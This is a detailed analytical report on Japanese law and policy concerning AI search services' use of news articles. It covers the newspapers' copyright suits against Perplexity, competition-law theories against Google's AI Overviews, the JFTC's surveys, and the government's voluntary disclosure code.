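|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Damages sought | About 2.168 billion yen | 2.2 billion yen each |
| Copyright claims | Copying and public transmission | Copying, adaptation and public transmission |
| Other claims | Lost advertising income, as a tort | False statements that damage a business's reputation |
| Orders sought | Stop copying, delete the copies | Stop copying and transmission, stop false answers under the papers' names |

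#### The Yomiuri's 119,467 articles

The Yomiuri's Tokyo, Osaka and western Japan companies sued together. They allege that Perplexity took 119,467 articles from the Yomiuri's website and sent users answers that resembled them. They put the loss at 16,500 yen per article, based on the usual licence fee. That comes to 1.97 billion yen, somewhat less than the sum claimed. The difference is almost exactly a tenth, which is what Japanese claimants customarily add for lawyers' fees:

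$$119{,}467\times 16{,}500\times 1.1\approx 2.168\ \text{billion yen}.$$

The calculation counts articles that Perplexity obtained, not answers that reproduced them, so the size of the claim depends heavily on whether Article 30-4 covers the internal copies made in fetching. If it does, the Yomiuri can claim only for articles whose expression appeared in an answer, and the number could be far lower. If it doesn't, each fetched article may count, including those from which Perplexity's answers took only facts. The Yomiuri has said the sum may rise after further investigation.

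The Yomiuri also hopes its suit will raise questions about the rules for generative AI, according to The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025).

#### The Asahi and the Nikkei

According to MLex's *Japan's Nikkei, Asahi newspapers sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025), the Asahi and the Nikkei allege that Perplexity has copied and stored their articles, and repeatedly shown the copied material to users, since at least June 2024. They say Perplexity ignored the robots.txt instructions they had used to refuse the use of their articles. If they prove this, and if the enforcement rule applies to services like Perplexity's, Perplexity cannot rely on Article 47-5. The court would then mainly have to decide whether the answers contained protected expression and whether Article 30-4 covered the copies used to produce them.

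Some of the material came from Nikkei articles available only to paying members, and some from articles the Asahi had supplied to partner companies. A partner's website has its own robots.txt file, so the Asahi may also need to show what that file contained. For the Nikkei's paid articles, Ota and Sasaki suggest that laws on protected business data and unauthorised computer access might also be relevant.

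The two newspapers also complain that Perplexity named them as sources for answers that contradicted their articles or contained false information. For this claim, they rely on a provision of the Unfair Competition Prevention Act that forbids false statements harmful to a competitor's reputation. A more accurate answer may weaken the newspapers' copyright claim and help Perplexity defend itself against this one. The newspapers also have to show that Perplexity competes with them, which should be easier now that people read its answers instead of articles.

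#### Perplexity's defence and the state of the cases

Perplexity disputes the claims in both suits, according to two 2026 entries in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* and *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use*. The entries have machine-written summaries and don't describe Perplexity's arguments.

Perplexity might make the same argument in Japan that it has made in similar American cases. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that the company blamed infringing answers on users' queries and denied "any volitional conduct" of its own. This argument may be less persuasive in Japan. In 2011 Japan's Supreme Court held that a company offering remote television recording could itself be the one making the copies, even though customers chose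 the programmes, because the company fed the broadcasts into the machines. An AI search service likewise finds the article and feeds it to the model, while the user only asks a question.

Perplexity could also dispute that Japanese law applies. The General Understanding lists several facts that make Japanese law more likely to apply, and one is that a service transmits output containing existing works to users in Japan. The newspapers are better placed on this point than they would be in a case about training, because a company can train a model entirely on foreign servers but must send answers to Japan to serve readers there.

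Neither suit appears to have produced a judgment. Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, lists the Asahi and Nikkei suit as ongoing. Japanese courts have no public online docket like the American federal one and hold much of the preparation in closed sessions, so outsiders may learn little before the court rules.

#### The protests of December 2025

Other news organizations have complained without suing. On 1 December 2025 the Mainichi, the Sankei and Kyodo sent Perplexity written protests, and 48 newspapers that belong to Kyodo issued their own statement, according to the association's April 2026 slides. The dispute therefore involves many more publishers than the three largest plaintiffs. The protests make it harder for Perplexity to say later that it didn't know the publishers objected, although they don't add evidence that a court has tested. They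 also cost much less than a lawsuit, which matters to a regional paper.

### A legal duty to respect refusals

The legal duty that the association asked for in April 2026 would matter most in the parts of AI search where copyright protection is now weakest. The table is based on the assumptions that the Aosawa Shimbun has refused the service's crawler and that the duty covers the collection of articles.

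| Answer | Present law | With the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in new words | Probably lawful | Collecting the article is unlawful, but the service may get the facts elsewhere |
| Close paraphrase | Depends on how similar it is | Collecting the article is unlawful, however similar the answer |
| Copied sentences | Probably infringes | Much the same result, with easier proof |

The newspaper would no longer have to compare thousands of answers with thousands of articles. It could instead show that a crawler accessed its site even though a file on the site barred that crawler. This is a big advantage against a service that writes a different answer for each user, provided the service doesn't disguise its crawler.

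A duty could also make companies more willing to pay. 成原 thinks the risk of losing a copyright case has encouraged AI companies in the United States to sign contracts with publishers, and that this risk is low in Japan, at least for training. He suggests that the Diet consider removing Article 30-4's protection from anyone who circumvents technical measures to copy. This would make the legal position of both sides clearer.

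Ota and Sasaki note that the exceptions for data analysis in Britain, the European Union and Singapore require lawful access to the material, and that Singapore's expressly excludes people who get around a paywall. Japan's exception has no such condition, so it may cover even analysis of pirated copies. Adding one would help the Nikkei with its members-only articles, but not the Aosawa Shimbun with a story that anyone can open.

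#### The case against

The most serious objection is that the duty would give publishers some control over facts. The General Understanding explains that copyright leaves ideas free partly to protect freedom of expression and scholarship, and the same reasoning applies to facts. If every website could legally bar machines from reading a public page, the hospital company could keep its closure notice out of AI answers. The facts would still be free to use, but harder to find. The Diet could limit the duty to news publishers, but it would then have to decide who counts as one.

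Besides chatbots, companies also use Article 30-4 to develop image recognition, to test equipment and to study how software works. The subcommittee warned against accidentally harming these uses when interpreting the Article for generative AI. Ueno has argued since 2016 that Japan should take advantage of its unusually broad exception, and calls the country a "paradise" for machine learning. A general right of refusal would take away one of the main things that set Japan apart.

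Ota and Sasaki cite another lawyer, Matsushita, who sees little need for more protection at the training stage. He argues that training matters to copyright owners only when the AI outputs something similar to their works, and that they can then sue over the output. His argument is fairly convincing for training but less so for AI search, where an answer can replace a visit to the newspaper's website without resembling its article. But treating that loss as a legal wrong would go beyond what copyright has traditionally protected, and supporters of the duty should acknowledge this.

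成原 says that if AI developers had to ask every owner for permission first, the expense would make development very difficult. A duty to obey a machine-readable refusal would cost much less, since a crawler can read robots.txt in a fraction of a second. His objection therefore applies mainly to the consent rule that the association would ideally like.

A duty limited to services that fetch articles to answer the public's questions would avoid most of the problems with training and research. There would still be a difficulty over facts, and the government would still have to enforce the duty against companies abroad. The duty would also change little for Google, which already obeys robots.txt, unless the law gave publishers the right to allow a crawler for one purpose and refuse it for another.

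## Does tying AI answers to ordinary search break Japanese competition law?

It may, but nobody has ruled on it. The association's charge fits an unusual Japanese offence. The JFTC would have to show that newspapers depend on Google and that Google took unfair advantage of this, but not that Google is a monopolist. The charge was strongest before August 2026, because until then publishers could not keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without damaging their ordinary search listings. Its weak points are that a regional newspaper earns little from the visitors Google sends and has no contract with Google for search.

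The theory is that the Aosawa Shimbun needs to appear in Google's search results. If one permission covers both ordinary search and AI answers, Google can make appearing in search conditional on supplying content for the AI answers. Google doesn't have to threaten the newspaper or even ask, because the newspaper already lets Googlebot crawl its site.

### The charge in Japanese

The Antimonopoly Act's term for the offence is 優越的地位の濫用, literally "abuse of a superior position". It is usually translated as "abuse of a superior bargaining position", but journalists' versions vary. Jiji Press translated 優越的地位 as "superior bargaining position" in a bilingual report, *「報道機関と真摯に協議を」 新聞協会、IT大手への配信で見解* (2023). The agency later used "dominant bargaining position" in *Japan Watchdog to Investigate AI Online Search Services* (2025) and "dominant position" in *Japan FTC to Conduct Media Survey over AI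 Article Use* (2026).

Calling a superior bargaining position a "dominant position" is misleading because the latter term refers to a different offence in European law. A European regulator has to define a market and show that the company dominates it. Under the JFTC's 2010 guidelines on abuse of a superior bargaining position, a company only has to be the stronger party in relation to a particular trading partner and does not need to dominate a market.

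### What the JFTC would have to show

Article 2(9)(v) of the Act forbids a company from using its superior position in certain ways that are unjust "in light of normal business practices". The company may not make a regular trading partner buy something unrelated to their dealings or provide money, services or other economic benefits. It also may not set or change the terms of trade to the partner's disadvantage. The association complains that Google "forces us to provide" content, which resembles making a partner provide economic benefits. The broader ban on disadvantageous terms might also apply.

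A 2005 banking case, which the JFTC describes in the guidelines, has much the same structure. Some small companies relied on Japan's largest bank for loans and couldn't quickly borrow elsewhere. When they applied for a loan, the bank told them or hinted that they also had to buy an interest-rate swap, a contract to exchange one set of interest payments for another. If a borrower declined, the loan officer came back with a manager. In the newspapers' case, the search listing corresponds to the loan and the articles to the swap. Google's technical setting has the same effect as the bank's repeated requests. The lack of personal pressure probably doesn't help Google, since the JFTC counts a partner as forced if it cannot in practice avoid complying.

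#### Dependence

A company has a superior position over a trading partner if losing the company's business would cause the partner so much trouble that it would have to accept very unfavourable demands. The JFTC considers how much of the partner's sales depend on the company, how strong the company is in its market, how easily the partner could switch, and other facts such as the difference in size between the two.

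Most of this points to Google's superiority. Bing is far too small for the Aosawa Shimbun to replace its Google visitors there. But the share of the newspaper's sales that comes from Google points the other way. The JFTC normally divides the weaker party's sales to the stronger one by the weaker party's total sales, and the Aosawa Shimbun sells Google nothing. Even if the JFTC counted all the income that depends on search visits, that would be only 99 million yen out of 10 billion in the earlier example, or about 1 per cent, an unwelcome loss but one the newspaper would survive.

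A web-only publisher that gets 40 per cent of its visits from search would have a much better case, because losing its traffic from Google might ruin it. But the association doesn't represent such publishers.

The low share may not defeat the newspapers' claim, since the JFTC weighs it alongside other factors, including the stronger company's growth prospects. A newspaper could therefore argue that it will need Google more as its print readers disappear. Past reports also suggest that the JFTC's threshold for finding that a digital platform has a superior bargaining position isn't very high. In a 2021 note to the OECD, Japan said that platforms are often in such a position when they deal with news media over advertising. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Japan FTC Published Report on Mobile OS and App Distribution Sector Inquiry*, the JFTC thought Google and Apple "highly likely" to hold one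 over app developers. These were general assessments, though, and no company had the chance to contest them in court.

#### A transaction without a contract

The offence concerns how a company treats a trading partner, and it isn't obvious that the Aosawa Shimbun is a trading partner of Google. The newspaper has never signed anything with Google about search. Google copies its pages because its robots.txt file doesn't forbid it, and the newspaper gets visitors because Google finds the pages useful.

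The JFTC has treated a similar exchange as a transaction before. In 2019 it drafted guidelines on abuse of a superior bargaining position in "transactions" between digital platforms and consumers who provide personal information, according to Jones Day's *JFTC Publishes Draft Guidelines On Abuse Of Superior Bargaining Position*. The JFTC adopted the final version on 17 December that year, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. A newspaper gives Google pages and gets visitors, much as a user of a free service gives the platform data and gets the service.

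But someone who signs up for a free service normally accepts its terms of use, while a newspaper does not accept any terms by leaving its website open to Googlebot. Jones Day also considered the scope of the draft ambiguous. Newspapers that have advertising contracts with Google are clearly its trading partners, but Google could reply that those contracts are unrelated to AI answers.

Publishers have already run into a similar problem under American law. 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, reports that a federal court dismissed antitrust claims against Google partly because the plaintiffs had not shown an agreement. A Japanese authority could take a broader view of what counts as dealing with someone, but this point may well be the hardest part of the association's case.

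The same requirement makes the offence a poor fit for Perplexity. The newspapers have no contract with it for their articles either, and they could easily do without the visitors it sends. The offence fits LY Corp. much better, because newspapers supply articles to Yahoo! Japan under contract and many Japanese people read news there.

#### Disadvantage

Suppose the Aosawa Shimbun earns *v* a year from the visitors that ordinary Google search still sends. Let *a* be the income it loses because Google uses its own articles in AI answers, after subtracting anything it earns from the links in those answers. If it has to accept or refuse both uses together, it stays in Google as long as

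$$v>a.$$

With separate controls, the newspaper would refuse the AI use whenever *a* was above zero, unless Google paid it at least *a*. In the earlier example, the newspaper still earns about 83 million yen a year from search visits after the loss to AI summaries. If nearly all of that comes from Google, *v* is about 83 million yen. Google could therefore expect the newspaper to stay even if the AI use cost it tens of millions of yen a year and Google paid nothing.

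But *a* is much smaller than the total damage from AI Overviews, because much of that damage would continue even if they didn't use the newspaper's text. For the maternity-ward story, which Google could get elsewhere, *a* may be close to zero. It could even be negative, because a newspaper that opts out also loses its link in the answer. For an investigation that nobody else has published, *a* could be most of the damage.

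This makes lost traffic a weak measure of the disadvantage. A better measure is the fee the newspaper might have charged if Google had needed its consent. The newspaper could also argue that the JFTC should consider newspapers as a group. Under the guidelines, the JFTC is more likely to find a threat to fair competition when a company systematically disadvantages many trading partners. Google applied the same control to every website. Since refusal works better when many newspapers join in, their combined loss from being unable to refuse is larger than one would estimate from the individual values of *a*.

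Google might reply that newspapers benefit from the links in AI Overviews. The guidelines allow a retailer, for example, to ask a supplier to help pay for advertising of the supplier's own goods, if the supplier agrees freely and the payment doesn't exceed the direct benefit. The JFTC doesn't count indirect benefits, such as better treatment in future dealings. By analogy, visits through the links in an Overview should count in Google's favour, but permission to remain in ordinary search should not. Pew's finding that people rarely click a cited source suggests that the direct benefit is small.

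#### Normal business practices

Google can argue that search engines have always copied pages and shown extracts without paying. However, a company can't defend its conduct merely by showing that it is common in the industry, because the JFTC defines normal business practices as those it would approve of from the standpoint of fair competition. Newspapers can also reply that they accepted the older practice because it brought them readers.

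It also matters whether Google could reasonably have separated the two uses. The JFTC accepts some requirements that would otherwise look abusive when they are really needed, such as making a manufacturer buy particular materials to keep quality consistent. Google had called a separate control a huge engineering challenge, but 9to5Google's *Google’s AI Mode is ‘the definition of theft,’ publishers say* reports that court documents show Google had considered opt-out controls and decided against them. Google may have needed some time to build the control it now offers, but it would have trouble arguing that search can't work with one.

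### Monopolisation and tying

The JFTC could also consider two other parts of the Antimonopoly Act, which focus more on competition between companies than on how a company treats a weaker partner.

| Possible violation | What the JFTC would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a superior bargaining position | Google used newspapers' dependence to disadvantage them unfairly | No contract for search, and little income from it |
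| Private monopolisation | Google excluded other businesses and substantially restrained competition in a market | Newspapers are not rival search engines |
| Tying | Google unjustly forced others to take a second product, or to deal with it, along with the first | AI answers may not be a separate product |

The JFTC prioritises cases of exclusionary private monopolisation when the company's market share exceeds about 50 per cent, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. Google's share of search is well above that. Under the JFTC's guidelines on exclusionary private monopolisation, excluding competitors breaks the law only if it also substantially restrains competition in a particular market.

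Rival AI search services are the most plausible victims of such exclusion. A newspaper can block OpenAI's search crawler and ask for payment to let it back in, but it had no such leverage over Google before the opt-out. Google therefore had free access to fresh news that its rivals might have to buy or do without. The theory is fairly strong in principle, but the JFTC would need evidence that Google's advantage held its rivals back, which may be hard to show while chatbot use in Japan is growing. The remedy might also do nothing for newspapers, since giving every AI service the articles for free would also make competition between them fairer.

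#### The report of June 2025

The Japan Fair Trade Commission's *生成AIに関する実態調査報告書 ver.1.0* (2025), on competition in generative AI, discusses tying. For the report, the commission invited comments between 2 October and 22 November 2024, received 712, and interviewed about 50 companies, experts and authorities. Few of them described specific anticompetitive conduct, although some worried about the future.

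One foreign AI developer complained that a competitor had built AI into a digital product that was already dominant among business customers. Another argued that its own AI functions were improvements to an existing service, not a separate product, so adding them wasn't tying. It also said that adding them increased competition. A Japanese developer thought it natural for companies to put their own AI in their own services, since supporting other companies' products costs money, but wanted users to have alternatives.

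According to the JFTC, an AI company that is already strong in a digital service may break the law by building its model into that service if this makes it hard for other AI companies to find customers. The JFTC mentioned both private monopolisation and tying as possible violations.

This reasoning concerns the people who use AI, while the newspapers supply material for it. Nobody forces the resident looking for maternity wards to buy AI Overviews. The tying rule also covers forcing someone to do business with the company in other ways, which may fit the newspapers' situation better. They would still face the argument that an AI answer is part of search. The American court dismissed the tying claim for lack of proof of a separate product.

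### Google's case for integrated search

The *Telegraph* found that Google had called publishers "free riders" in a submission to the British regulator, according to the News/Media Alliance, a trade group of American publishers that opposes Google on this issue. Google also argued against letting publishers choose whether their content appears in AI Overviews. The "free riders" claim has some merit, because Google sends newspapers visitors without charging for each one and pays to run the search engine.

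Combining the two kinds of search can also be defended on economic grounds. A single crawl puts less load on newspapers' servers than two, and a single index is cheaper to keep up to date. Users can get an answer and a list of links from one service. If Google had to get permission from every website first, negotiating with millions of owners would be enormously expensive, and many useful pages would be left out because nobody replied. A strict rule could also make it harder for Google to compete with ChatGPT.

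These are good reasons to let Google collect pages once and show AI answers in its search engine, but much weaker reasons to deny publishers a choice. Google's own switch lets a website opt out of AI answers without a second crawl. Including pages by default also avoids most of the cost of negotiation, even if owners can opt out later.

Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, replied that if Google provided all the value, it would let publishers opt out. Publishers now can, but a high participation rate would be only weak evidence that they think the bargain is fair. Many may stay in because they fear losing their place in Top Stories, or because a rival's article would replace theirs.

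### The JFTC's inquiries

The JFTC's interest in how platforms treat newspapers predates AI search. In February 2021, after a survey of digital advertising, it urged the big technology companies to clarify their terms with news outlets. It later decided that little had improved, according to a Kyodo report on Nordot.

#### The 2023 report on news distribution

On 21 September 2023 the JFTC published a report on the distribution of news content. The report was based on questionnaires from 220 media businesses and 2,000 consumers and interviews with 65 companies and other interested parties, according to a summary of the JFTC's announcement. It described six kinds of conduct that might break the Antimonopoly Act. Four concerned Yahoo! Japan and other news portals. For example, a portal might refuse to renegotiate a contract after a change in its layout had sharply cut visits to newspapers'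 own sites. The other two concerned search engines, which might, for example, push news from rival platforms down the results.

The JFTC said that using articles for free or for a very low price could be an abuse, according to Asia News Network's *Japan Fair Trade Commission to launch investigation into use of news articles* (2025). This matters for the argument about transactions because it suggests that the JFTC doesn't think a company can escape the offence simply by paying nothing. The JFTC also wanted platforms to disclose how they set their fees, and it published the range of prices they paid. Sekiguchi's *Online platform payments for Japanese news media content revealed* (2023) describes that publication as an unusual step for the regulator.

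Within days, Yahoo said it might review its contracts with news providers but announced no specific plans (The Japan Times, 2023). The association published its response on 5 October. According to Jiji Press, the association wanted platforms to tell news organisations how much advertising income their articles brought in and how much of it the platforms passed on in fees. It also wanted the fees to reflect how well news attracts readers.

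#### The inquiry into AI search

On 24 December 2025 the JFTC announced that it would investigate AI search services, because using news articles without permission could be an abuse of a superior bargaining position. Jiji Press expected the inquiry to cover Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and LY Corp. *JFTC to scrutinize generative AI firms in survey on news-content distribution* (Sakamaki, 2025) adds Anthropic. According to Digital Watch's *Japan investigates AI search services over news use*, the JFTC's secretary general, Iwanari Hiroo, said generative AI was changing so quickly that the review would need care.

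More than six months later, on 8 July 2026, the JFTC said it had begun surveying about 370 media companies that run news websites. They belong to the association or to the equivalent bodies for magazines and commercial broadcasters. The JFTC is asking them about AI services' unauthorised use of articles and about article fees. It is also asking some 2,000 consumers how they use news sites. Jiji Press reported that the JFTC would also hold hearings with Google, LY Corp. and other technology companies. A senior official told reporters that the JFTC wanted to know whether the concerns about AI Overviews in Europe could also arise in Japan (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan begins survey of publishers in AI news-distribution study*).

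The JFTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, or said when it will. Publishers that answered the survey promptly described an arrangement that Google changed within weeks.

### What a fact-finding survey can lead to

A survey lets the JFTC describe how an industry works and explain which practices might be illegal. The JFTC can't use a survey to establish that Google broke the law, to fine Google or to order it to pay newspapers. Jiji Press reports that if the JFTC finds conduct that clearly or possibly violates the Act, it will urge the companies to improve.

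The JFTC can also use a survey to write more specific rules. In a 2026 survey report on intellectual property, know-how and data, it examined complaints that large companies were taking these from smaller ones for little or no payment. It questioned 40,000 companies, and 6,973 replied. Of the 3,824 that owned such assets, 603 said they had accepted terms they found unsatisfactory. The JFTC planned to publicise the results and draw up guidelines with two other agencies. Similar guidelines for AI search could settle whether allowing a crawler onto a website creates a transaction, which would help newspapers even if the JFTC never brought a case.

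To force Google to change, the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) would have to open a case about a suspected violation. According to the JFTC's outline of its procedure, it can then issue a warning, a cease-and-desist order or an order to pay a surcharge. It has to hear the company's views before it issues an order, and the company can ask the Tokyo District Court to revoke the order. A case could take years, but unlike a survey, it would let Google challenge the evidence against it.

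The surcharge for this offence is at most 1 per cent of the sales affected by a continuous abuse, according to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010). It's unclear what the JFTC would count as affected sales if Google neither pays newspapers nor charges them for search. An order to change its conduct would probably matter more to Google than the surcharge.

The JFTC could still examine how Google treated publishers before August 2026, but an order to provide an opt-out would now achieve much less. Fees may be the more important remaining question, since newspapers can withhold their articles but Google can decline to buy them. Wakui (和久井), a law professor at Kyoto University, has discussed similar doubts about the fees that Yahoo and other platforms pay for news. She argues that if platforms set these fees unfairly low, newspapers can't solve the problem individually. Besides competition law,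 she suggests options such as collective bargaining, collective management of copyright and a special statute.

The JFTC said in 2023 that newspapers can generally act together to request data, raise industry-wide issues and propose changes to a portal's layout, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted JFTC Report on News Content Distribution Inquiry*. Jointly setting a price for articles would be much riskier because it could break the Antimonopoly Act.

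## What has the Japanese government done about it so far?

Apart from the JFTC's survey, the government's main response has been a voluntary code. On 25 August 2026 it adopted the Principle Code, which asks generative AI businesses to disclose what data they use and how they collect it, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). The association got part of what it had asked for, including a reference to the data that AI search services retrieve. But companies can ignore the Code without breaking any law, and Google has already declined to follow two of its three principles.

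### Why Japan chose a voluntary code

Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026) notes that the Code is based on an AI law the Diet passed in May 2025. This AI Act is mainly meant to promote the technology. It requires businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the Act does not provide for fines.

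The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Business Software Alliance and the Japan Intellectual Property Association reminded the expert panel of this goal at the hearing on 21 April, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes. The Japan Intellectual Property Association argued that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules.

Some rights holders also accepted starting with a voluntary code. The Content Overseas Distribution Association, which represents Japanese content companies, said the Japanese way was to begin with a code and legislate if problems arose. Its representative wanted the government's help, comparing the association's dealings with American AI developers to a Little League team playing in the major leagues. The newspaper association was also willing to see how well a voluntary code worked before moving to the next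 stage.

Both sides worried that conscientious companies would bear the burden while others did nothing. Fukui, a panel member, thought that even a minimal change in the law could make the Code far more effective.

### How the Code works

The Code's method, "comply or explain", comes from Japan's stewardship code for institutional investors. A company either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. To accept the Code, a company posts a declaration on its website, describes what it does under each principle, and notifies the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat then adds the company to a public list with a link to the page, which the company should review once a year.

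According to the official filing form, the secretariat checks only that a company is in business and has published its page. It does not judge the quality of the company's explanation.

This method suits investment better than news, because a pension fund that dislikes an asset manager's explanation can move its money elsewhere, but the Aosawa Shimbun can't move its search traffic away from Google. Its remaining option is public pressure, and the Code discourages some of that by asking people not to criticise a company immediately just because it has withheld some items.

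#### Who is covered

The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* (official translation) applies to companies that offer generative AI systems to the public or build them into public services. It includes foreign companies if people in Japan can use their services. It therefore appears to cover AI Overviews, ChatGPT's search and Perplexity.

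The Code excludes companies that only do research and many systems that a company builds solely from its own data for a limited group. If the Aosawa Shimbun made a chatbot for its subscribers that answered only from its own archive, it would probably not have to disclose anything. Panel members found the boundary hard to follow, and the secretariat promised to publish answers to common questions.

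#### Principle 1: an outline for everyone

Under Principle 1, a company publishes an outline of its models, data and crawlers. The crawler information covers their names, their purpose, when they collected data, and whether the company uses other firms' crawlers. The company also reports on how it protects intellectual property, including obeying robots.txt, avoiding pirate sites, keeping training logs for a time, and giving rights holders somewhere to complain.

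The crawler names would help a newspaper that doesn't know which crawlers to block. But the Aosawa Shimbun can't learn from an outline which of its articles a company has or how often the company uses them.

#### Principle 2: answers for people going to law

Principle 2 is for rights holders who are in or preparing for legal proceedings, and for their lawyers. Suppose the Aosawa Shimbun finds an AI answer that repeats its lines about the clock and the mountain pass. The paper would send the AI company the story's web address, explain why it was asking, and promise to use the reply only for that purpose. The company would then say whether its data included that address, or the newspaper's site as a whole.

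The company has to answer only if it can easily check. It may charge a fee or limit the number of requests, but not so much that people give up asking. If its service is built on another company's model and it can't answer, it should name the model's developer.

A company that hasn't set up a way to answer should say when it expects to have one. However, if it gives grounds for saying that an answer is technically impossible, that counts as an explanation.

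#### Principle 3: answers for users

Principle 3 is for people who have made something with AI and then found a similar work online. They send the company the output, the prompt that produced it and the address of the similar work, and ask whether that address was in the data. They must also promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings.

This does little for newspapers. Tamura, a panel member, doubted that it would help anyone much, because courts generally infer copying from a close resemblance. A user who notices a resemblance can also decide not to publish.

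### The arguments of April 2026

The panel first met in October 2023, stopped in April 2024, and resumed in October 2025. The government invited comments on a draft of the Code from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 and received 2,161, including repeat submissions. Of these, 99 came from organisations. Some people thought a public list of companies would amount to regulation. Others wanted the government to stop a company from offering its service until it gave an adequate explanation.

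At the hearing on 21 April, a day after its statement on AI search, the association supported the draft but asked for more. The association's slides list its main requests:

- Companies should disclose the "knowledge data" they store for RAG as well as their training data.
- Publishers should be able to request information while they are still considering a lawsuit.
- They should be able to ask whether a company has particular content, and not only whether it has a particular address.
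- The government should press influential foreign companies to comply, and quickly consider legislation if they don't improve.

The Business Software Alliance thought the draft was already too strict. It feared that the public list, the demand for explanations and possible links to government contracts would make a voluntary code compulsory in practice. The Japan Intellectual Property Association was less critical. It wanted to begin with Principle 1, for developers only, and extend the Code in stages.

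#### Trade secrets

The software group said that details of training methods and data could reveal trade secrets, and that attackers could use technical settings to get around security systems. It pointed out that under the European rules such information goes mainly to regulators and to companies building on a model, whereas the Japanese draft called for giving it to everyone.

The newspaper association replied that the draft didn't ask for excessive detail and that a company facing real harm could explain itself instead. It also thought that keeping crawlers' names secret hurt publishers.

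Panel members Okada Atsushi and Okumura pressed the Japan Intellectual Property Association to say which of the government's sample disclosures would reveal a secret. The association had no agreed answer because its members' interests differ, but it mentioned model architecture and design. Newspapers need crawler names and data sources, and have little use for details of architecture or design.

Some public comments objected even to naming crawlers, because website owners would then learn who was collecting what. Ueno observed that search engines already seem to accept this, since many publish their crawlers' names. The software group said it was still checking with its members what they could disclose. The trade-secret argument is therefore reasonable for withholding details of model design, but weak for withholding the facts newspapers most want.

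#### Cost

The software group expected Principles 2 and 3 to be expensive to run and to encourage abusive claims. The newspaper association answered that requests also cost publishers money, so they wouldn't ask about everything. It hoped more openness would lead to contracts, which could save both sides money.

At a second hearing on 23 April, the AI company ABEJA spoke for 11 start-ups, according to 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026). ABEJA said that a small company often has nobody with the legal training to decide whether the person requesting disclosure owns the copyright. It also asked why copyright claims against AI companies deserved a special system of disclosure when cases about people's lives and health had none.

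At the same hearing, book and magazine publishers said that many rights holders had given up on suing because one person could hardly bear the burden of a trial. This only partly answers ABEJA's question, because the same is true of many other kinds of lawsuit.

The secretariat said at the panel's meeting on 18 August that it could hardly accept expense alone as a reason for not complying, according to the minutes in 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026).

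#### Feasibility

The Business Software Alliance called Principles 2 and 3 unworkable, arguing that nobody can trace an AI output back to one web address. That may be true, but Principle 2 only requires a company to say whether an address was among the data it collected, which it would check in its collection records rather than in the model.

ABEJA made a better version of the objection. A developer typically gives its crawler the address of a site's front page, and the crawler follows links from there. The developer then has a list of front pages but no ready list of the articles it downloaded, although it may be able to reconstruct one from logs. That would make it difficult to answer questions about single articles. But the Code's example of a request asks whether the crawler covered a *domain*, meaning the whole site. If ABEJA's description is right, a developer could answer that from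 its list of front pages.

For AI search the objection is weaker still, since a service that links to its sources keeps a record of them.

The Japan Intellectual Property Association raised a more serious objection to Principle 2, that a company expecting a lawsuit has no reason to volunteer evidence against itself. Okada Atsushi had similar doubts. The secretariat replied in August that some companies abroad had disclosed information without formal discovery, and that an AI company might be asked about a dispute in which it wasn't the defendant. Both are possible, but neither helps a newspaper much when it is preparing to sue the AI company itself.

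### What changed in the final text

The table compares the association's requests with the draft of December 2025 and the final Code.

| What the association wanted | December draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of data stored for RAG | No mention of RAG | Companies outline the types of data, including those for RAG |
| Crawlers that obey paywalls and robots.txt, and have public names | Included | Nearly the same wording |
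| Requests while a publisher is considering a lawsuit | The publisher must at least be preparing for proceedings | No change |
| Questions about particular content | Addresses and similar information only | A footnote rules them out |
| Benefits, such as subsidies, for companies that comply | A hope that the government would offer incentives | Removed |
| Legislation if foreign companies don't comply | Possible revision of the Code | "Appropriate measures", including revision |

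#### RAG

The reference to RAG is only a few words long, but it is the association's clearest gain, because a code limited to training would have missed most of the dispute over AI search. However, under Principle 1, a company outlines only the types of data it uses in RAG. An AI search service could probably comply by saying that it uses public web pages, including news, which the Aosawa Shimbun already knew.

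It is less clear whether a publisher can ask about RAG under Principle 2, which covers data for "training and validation, etc." but doesn't mention RAG. Principle 1 uses the same Japanese phrase and includes RAG data under it, according to the revised Japanese draft that the panel discussed in August. A publisher could argue that the phrase means the same thing in both principles. An AI company could reply that the government would have mentioned RAG again if it had wanted Principle 2 to cover it. The secretariat could settle this in its answers to common questions.

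#### robots.txt

The government kept the draft's line on robots.txt, which the association had supported. (The English translation of this line seems to ask AI companies to put up paywalls, but the Japanese draft refers to crawlers that obey other people's paywalls.) The government's text also says companies should publish their practice for each user agent and announce changes, which would help with hidden crawlers.

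But Principle 1 only asks a company to disclose how far it has carried out this measure. It doesn't require the company to obey robots.txt, so one that openly says its user-triggered agent ignores the file, as Perplexity does, may still be complying with the principle.

The final text also leaves out the shared setting for ordinary search and AI search, which Tamura had suggested naming as a risk. Japan's commercial broadcasters told the panel on 23 April that zero-click searches damage their advertising business. They asked that AI companies not use a website for training or RAG if its owner objects, but the government did not adopt this request.

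#### Particular content

The association lost most clearly on the footnote about content. Under it, a newspaper may ask whether a company collected data from its website, but not whether the company has a copy of a particular article from any source.

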